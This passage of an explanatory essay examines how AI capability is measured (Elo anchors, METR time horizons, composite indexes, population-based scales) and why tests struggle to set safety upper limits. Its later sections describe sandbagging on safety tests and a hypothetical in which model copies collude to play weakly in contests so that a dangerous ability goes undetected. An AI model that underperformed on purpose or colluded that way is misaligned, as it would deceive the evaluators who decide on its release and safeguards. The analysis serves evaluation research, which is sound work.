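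OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was large enough for such a comparison. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations sometimes break down. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars". Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve the problem, so the agents did better on it than any human organisation had. But one success with one team size gives only one point on a curve, so it doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have been enough or what 100,000 could do.

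Evaluators would also need a human curve for comparison, and it would be very expensive to give the same year-long project to companies of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. Companies differ in how well they are run, just as teams of agents do, so a system might outperform one company of 1,000 people and not another. The human baseline will also change as companies use more AI, so evaluators would have to specify whether the people in the comparison may use it and, if so, which models.

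## Whether a relative rating shows progress or only rank

As people adopt AI, the human baseline shifts, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI has improved. Ratings from contests between models have a similar problem because the opponents improve too. Suppose three models have ratings of 1500, 1600 and 1700, and each improves enough to beat its old self 85% of the time. Their chances against each other stay the same, so their ratings still show which model is best but don't rise to reflect the improvement.

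### Anchors and chains

Evaluators can reveal the improvement by keeping an old model in the pool as an anchor with a fixed rating. Better models win more often against the anchor, until they win nearly every game and it saturates. A model 800 points ahead already wins 99% of its games against the anchor. With 1,000 games, the standard error of a rating is about 11 points if the opponents are equally strong, but about 55 points if one is 800 points ahead, because the estimate then depends on only about ten losses. Reducing the error to 11 points would take about 25 times as many games.

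A chain of anchors avoids these lopsided matches. Each new model plays a slightly older one, which has already played one older still. If neighbouring models are 200 points apart, about 180 games per link measure each gap with an error of 30 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error over ten links is 30 × √10, or about 95 points, which is less than 5% of the 2,000 points the chain covers. Playing four times as many games would halve the error.

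When Game Arena's researchers simulated adding a strong newcomer to their pool, the newcomer's rating settled 61 to 71 points too low. Errors in the same direction add up, so if each new model were underrated by that much relative to the one before it, the tenth would be rated about 650 points too low.

A chain also assumes that strength is transitive. Suppose each new model beats its predecessor 70% of the time, partly because its developer trained it against that predecessor. Two such links imply that a model beats the one two generations earlier 84% of the time, which is a gap of 294 rating points. If it actually wins only 70% of those matches, the gap in direct play is 147 points. Evaluators can detect this error by also arranging matches between models two or three links apart. They can't check the whole chain this way, because the newest model would beat the oldest nearly every time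 whether the chain was accurate or not.

### Steps of equal size

With a sound anchor, a rating can show that models have improved at the contest. It is harder to say by how much. In this invented example, the best model gains 200 points every year:

| Year | Rating | Odds of beating the first year's model | Chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
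| 3 | 1400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 1600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The rating rises steadily, while each year the odds rise faster and the chance of winning rises more slowly. All three columns describe the same results, so whether progress seems to be speeding up depends on which one you plot.

Some critics conclude that a chart of AI capability has no good vertical axis. A measure can rank models correctly and still exaggerate some of the gaps between them and understate others. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero, which Elo ratings lack. A model rated 2000 isn't twice as capable as one rated 1000, because adding 1,000 points to both ratings would change no prediction. Elo ratings do have equal steps in one sense, since every 200 points multiplies the odds of winning by 3.2. But equal steps in the odds of winning aren't necessarily equal steps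 in skill, and two chess engines that nearly always draw can have similar ratings despite a larger difference in skill.

The objection is weaker against a sudden change of pace. Suppose a score rises by 10 a year until it reaches 100, and by 20 a year after that. If true capability is the square of the score, it was rising by 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 a year just before the change and by 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 just after. The pace doubles on both scales, as it would under any smooth conversion that keeps the models in the same order and doesn't go flat at a score of 100. A sharp bend can therefore be evidence of faster progress even if nobody knows the right scale, while a gradual acceleration may come from the choice of scale alone.

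The best reply to the critics is that some measures already have units. Bits, dollars and hours have a true zero and equal steps, so we can say that one compressed file is half as long as another, or that one agent earned twice as much as another. These units give people a definite quantity to argue about, and a customer can decide what an hour of saved work is worth, though earning twice as much doesn't mean an agent is twice as intelligent.

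### Tasks measured in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by the hours a person needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. The model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the version of the test that METR used until the spring of 2026. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR pays professionals to attempt each one, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve:

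ln(odds of success) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, it is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed at 35% of tasks twice that long, and its 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If β is the same for all models, this is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

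GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has reached about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Even on a scale of hours, equal gains may not be equal improvements in ability. Opus 4.6 gained 7 hours over Opus 4.5, more than the 5 hours gained through all earlier progress, but hardly anyone would say that AI improved more in those ten weeks than in its whole previous history. Counting doublings gives a more believable comparison, with about 1.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

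Doublings of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks.

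### When tasks take too long to time

Long horizons are also hard to measure in practice. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test had few tasks hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

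Kinniment and colleagues released an updated test in November. It includes much longer tasks, with estimates of how long people would need to complete them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had already relied on experts' estimates for 29% of the earlier tasks because it had no valid human times for them.

Timing people properly would be slow and expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial with developers, four attempts at a 160-hour task would cost $96,000, and 50 such tasks would cost $4.8 million. Each attempt would take a month of full-time work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from a working week to a working month in about seven months, so METR would have to start timing people on the next set of tasks almost immediately.

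Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time were doubled, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, while a consistent error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the measured trend.

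### Whose hours, and on what work

Time horizons also depend on the tasks and on whose working times are used. In early 2026, horizons based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, were almost four times as long as METR's, though both doubled at a similar rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* suggests some reasons for the gap. Its human times are a language model's estimates for a typical AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR timed experienced contractors and let them use AI on some tasks.

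The gap is far wider for everyday work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success for the same models. The horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and such charts shouldn't be read as forecasts of which jobs AI can take over. But the ratios may be this large partly because of the 80% threshold. If a quarter of the requests at a company are impossible, for instance, no model can succeed at 80% of them, however short they are.

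METR's new test includes work that depends on judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and that models were clearly below it a year ago. A single time horizon can't represent both this result and success at a week's worth of programming.

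### Many tests on one scale

Composite indexes try to cover more kinds of work by joining many tests together. Anson Ho and colleagues explain the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They treat each benchmark as a single large task:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose that on an old benchmark with a = 1, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%. Y is 2 units of capability ahead of X. On a newer, harder benchmark that also has a = 1, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, so Z is 2 units ahead of Y. Z is therefore 4 units ahead of X, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale can keep working after old benchmarks saturate, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones and testing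 some of the same models on both.

The result depends on the steepness. If the new benchmark has a = 2, the same scores put C only 1 unit above B and 3 above A. The fit estimates a from other models' scores, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. A different curve might fit about as well and give different gaps. The units are also arbitrary, and GPT-5's score on the index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

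Newer benchmarks may well be steeper because they have longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its successor 99%. Their scores differ by one point on one-step tasks, but they are 36% and 61% on tasks where 50 steps must all go right. If the fit underestimates how steep the newer tests are, steady progress will seem to speed up once most scores come from those tests. METR's horizons could show the same false acceleration, because its test combines very short tasks with long ones.

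### Difficulty for the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to base the units on people instead. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Each further level means that a tenth as many people succeed, whatever the subject.

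Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from existing tests, such as the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a question, the success rate of the people who attempted it and a description of those people, and ask the model to estimate the success rate for the world's population.

To check such estimates, they had models predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one group, such as the younger participants. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, a test given in many countries, it was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions had a correlation of between about 0.5 and 0.7 with the true rates. The group's own unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ordering of the questions worse. This is discouraging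 because going from one sample to the whole world is a much larger step than the one they checked.

Romero and colleagues show how unequal the steps on an uncalibrated scale can be. They had a language model grade questions from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, using written rules that assumed success would fall tenfold with each level. They estimate that it fell about 32-fold per level for the volume of material, 5-fold for knowledge, and hardly at all for comprehension.

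A scale based on the share of people who can answer a question also has an upper limit. If only one of the world's roughly 8 billion people can answer a question, it is at level 9.9 when B = 10, and the scale has no level for questions that nobody can answer. The practical limit is much lower, because finding out whether one person in a million can answer a question would require testing millions of people.

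### Agreement about when progress sped up

If scales with different weaknesses bent at the same time, faster progress would be the simplest explanation, but the current evidence is less consistent. In their post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the bend in OpenAI's loss to February 2026. METR dates the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark index to October 2025. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 and now double more than three times a year, but in January Cotra still found it unclear whether the recent trend was faster than the old one.

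These dates come from different companies, so they can't be compared directly. A better test would take one company's models in order of release and measure each one's loss on fresh text, its results in games against a chain of frozen opponents, its score on an index with and without the newest benchmarks, and the time people need to finish a fixed project with it. If the trend changed slope at the same model on every measure, the change would be unlikely to come from the choice of units. If the index changed slope only when it included the newest benchmarks, those benchmarks would be a more likely cause than the models.

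Disagreement between the scales would be harder to interpret, because progress in text prediction and in long reasoning, for example, could speed up at different times without any of the scales being wrong. In that case "AI progress" would have no single speed, and anyone claiming that its speed had doubled would need to say which ability they meant.

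## What a score above human level can rule out

A rating can show that one model is ahead of another, but safety decisions often depend on an upper limit on what a model can do. Before releasing a model, a developer may need to show that it can't run a cyberattack by itself or do an AI researcher's job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies built around such limits. A 90% win rate against last year's model doesn't show whether a new model is below them.

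### How a test stops setting a limit

Evaluators can rarely test a dangerous ability directly, so they test something easier that the ability requires. A model that can't finish a one-day research project presumably can't replace a researcher, but finishing the project doesn't show that it can.

The Rasch formula shows how much information is lost when a model solves every task on a test. Suppose a test has 50 tasks of difficulty 1500, and the dangerous task has a difficulty of 2500. A model that solves 25 of the 50 has an ability of about 1500, so it has a 0.3% chance of solving the dangerous task. Allowing for luck on the test, the chance is still below 1%. A model that solves all 50 has an ability of at least 1984, with 95% confidence, which gives it at least a 5% chance. A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability, so the true chance could also be 99%.

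A test of the dangerous ability itself stops being able to rule out that ability even earlier, long before it saturates. If the tasks are realistic break-ins, a model that succeeds at 30% ranks above one that succeeds at 10%, but neither score rules out an attack. Even a score of zero leaves some doubt, because a model that fails 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 3%, with 95% confidence. With a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

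Public hacking tests no longer show the limits of what the best models can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily pass the older tests, which are scripted challenges or searches for old bugs. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his agents beat every public test within four weeks and that his team considered the tests "useless" by late 2025. He sells simulated attacks, so he has some interest in saying this, but GPT-6 Astra's full marks on the original ExploitBench support his claim. Models' scores differ again on the newer flaws, but GPT-6 Astra exploited 39% of them, which is enough to make it clearly dangerous.

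US agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Once models pass a test, their results no longer show an upper limit on their abilities, even if the test is secret.

### A survey in place of tests

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that most of its automated evaluations for AI research "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy", as quoted in *The Memo* (2026). A system card describes a model's abilities and risks, and ASL-4 is a safety level with stricter protections. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

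METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so 16 people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a different answer and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection, but one of them never answered the question directly. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that it would help decide whether ASL-4 applied.

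METR also objected to the threshold itself. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, research could become much faster without AI fully replacing the researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence is reasonable, but it comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

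Later models were no easier to test. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. That reasoning assumes no sudden jump in ability, but such a jump is one of the things an upper limit is supposed to rule out. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

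Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, replaces the earlier threshold with one based on how much AI speeds up the company's progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold of this kind doesn't require ever harder tasks, but the speed-up has to be measured precisely, and METR's estimates for Anthropic still differ widely.

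Another part of the August report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers don't want). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

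Their agreement therefore depends on an upper limit to what the models can do, which is getting harder to establish. If a future model has the dangerous abilities, no test can provide a reassuring limit, and the case for releasing it will have to rest on safeguards and alignment. Alignment is no easier to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests.

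### What a high score shows

A high score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, but not how reliably it does them or what else it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* includes easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models, which got 96% to 98% on single tries, averaged 85.8% when several related tries all had to succeed. Much of the drop comes from requiring several successes, since a model with a 97% chance on each of four independent tries succeeds on all four only 88.5% of the time. The questions also exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the makers started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

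All five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A hospital needs a model to read charts correctly every time, but someone using one to break into a network needs only one success. A safety limit should therefore usually be based on a model's best result in many tries, though most customers care more about its worst.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looks for other uses of a saturated test. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce a result. Once agents were nearly perfect, their logs revealed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in one of the files. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the test, but it was still saturated, with one agent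 scoring 100% and several scoring 97.4%. The best agents also did about as well on papers from mostly new fields, such as physics and engineering.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Five agents repeated the test. Their average success rate was 93%, but their average stated confidence was only 32%, and it didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

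Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long as working with one. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit. These extra measurements help people decide which agent to use and what for, but they don't show what the agents can't do.

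A high score in one field is also weak evidence about other fields. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There is no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count, so two reasonable weightings could rank the same systems differently. Even if people who do well on IQ tests tend to have other abilities too, a model with the same score may not.

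Models' scores on different tests are often strongly correlated, so a single number can still be a useful summary. But a safety limit concerns one ability, and despite the correlation, a model with a modest overall score could be unusually good at hacking.

### What a low score shows

Uneven abilities also weaken the inference that a model that fails an easy task will fail a harder one. Models that can prove difficult theorems still miscount coffee mugs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that surprising errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Failing a task that people find easier is therefore evidence that a model can't do a dangerous task only if the dangerous task requires the easier one.

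A low score may also come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In the CORE-Bench study, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another, at the same reasoning setting. With the weaker scaffold, it once found an empty data folder, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted the wrong figure. With two other scaffolds, it ran the code and got the right answer. An evaluator who tried only the weaker scaffold might have concluded that half the tasks were beyond the model, but the model solved each of them with at least one scaffold.

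The same thing happened on a test that Anthropic used to assess risk. The blog post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associates with about 40 hours of expert work. The web notes *Claude Opus 4.6* give a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, apparently on the same task. That result alone would have put the model below the 300-fold mark.

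Too small a budget can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures when it got more attempts and larger budgets. A limit on what a model can do therefore applies only to a stated budget and set-up, and an attacker may have more money or better software than the evaluator.

A model might also sandbag, meaning do badly on purpose, for example if it detects a safety test and predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions. A deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like a mistake. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that these abilities, and the models' awareness of being tested, might be greater than the company believes.

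### Holding back in a contest

Contests give a model more incentive to do its best than fixed tests do. Greater skill keeps winning more matches, while ability beyond what full marks require adds nothing to a test score. This incentive works only if the model's goal is to win or the evaluator trains it by rewarding wins. A model that is trying to look weak can lose a contest on purpose as easily as it can fail a test.

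Contests between copies of one model carry an additional risk that both copies will play weakly, because the match is zero-sum but they share an interest in what happens afterwards. Suppose a copy gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a defeat, but every copy loses 5 if one reveals a dangerous ability, because the developer then restricts them all. If both copies play weakly, each wins half the time and averages 0. If one plays at full strength, it gains 1 for the win but loses 5 through the restrictions, leaving it 4 points down.

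They might not even need to communicate, because each could expect the other to reason the same way. Their relative ratings would also look normal, since equal underperformance cancels out just as equal improvement does. This example is hypothetical, but the price-fixing in Andon Labs' business simulations shows that agents can coordinate when doing so is profitable.

Collusion could also make copies look stronger than they are. When models set tasks for each other, a setter could hide a "random" number that its copy would probably choose too. Evaluators can reduce both problems by matching each model mainly with frozen older models and models from other developers. If a group of copies is holding back, its results against these opponents will fall, but evaluators would still have to work out whether the group was holding back or was never stronger.

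### Which measures could support a limit

Each type of measure can support some kind of upper limit, but the limits differ in how useful they are and what they assume. All of them assume that the model is trying and that the evaluator has set it up well.

| Measure | Limit that a poor result could support | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems | The model rarely solves such problems within a given budget | The problems have solutions that the test would accept |
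| Games | The model is weaker than a certain opponent | The dangerous task requires the same skill |
| Tasks set by models | The model can't do some tasks that another model can | The tasks are fair and resemble the dangerous one |
| Text prediction (loss) | The model lacks abilities that have appeared only at lower losses | Later training doesn't supply them |
| Paid work | The model can't complete most projects of a certain kind | The judges notice serious faults |
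| Productivity | AI speeds up a kind of work by less than a certain amount | People use the best available tools and record their output accurately |
| Scaling curves | More time or more agents wouldn't be enough | The curve continues beyond the range that evaluators tested |

Game results are among the weakest evidence for a limit on a model's abilities. A language model that loses to Stockfish, for example, could run Stockfish if it had tools. Tasks set by models are also weak evidence, because they test only what the current setters can think of. If every model in a contest lacks a dangerous ability, they may never set a task that would reveal it in a new model. When no program or person can check the answers, even a low score is doubtful. In SepaRank, a solver can lose points for contradicting a setter's false answer.

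Scores on paid work can support broader conclusions about what a model can't do. Claude Fable 5's low score on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that it couldn't do most freelance projects of that kind with the set-up tested. But a model could fail at architecture and animation and still be dangerous at hacking.

Productivity is the closest measure to Anthropic's new threshold, so going from a result to a decision takes the fewest steps. But productivity estimates can show that the threshold is still some way off only if the whole plausible range is below a doubling.

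Scaling curves could make the other limits more useful by showing how quickly results improve with spending. Suppose a model completes 1% of a set of realistic attacks with $10 per attempt, 2% with $100 and 4% with $1,000. If success keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in spending, an attacker who spends $100,000 per attempt will succeed 16% of the time. An evaluator who tested only at $10 might have treated the 1% as negligible. The forecast could be too high or too low, because it extends the curve to 100 times the largest budget tested.
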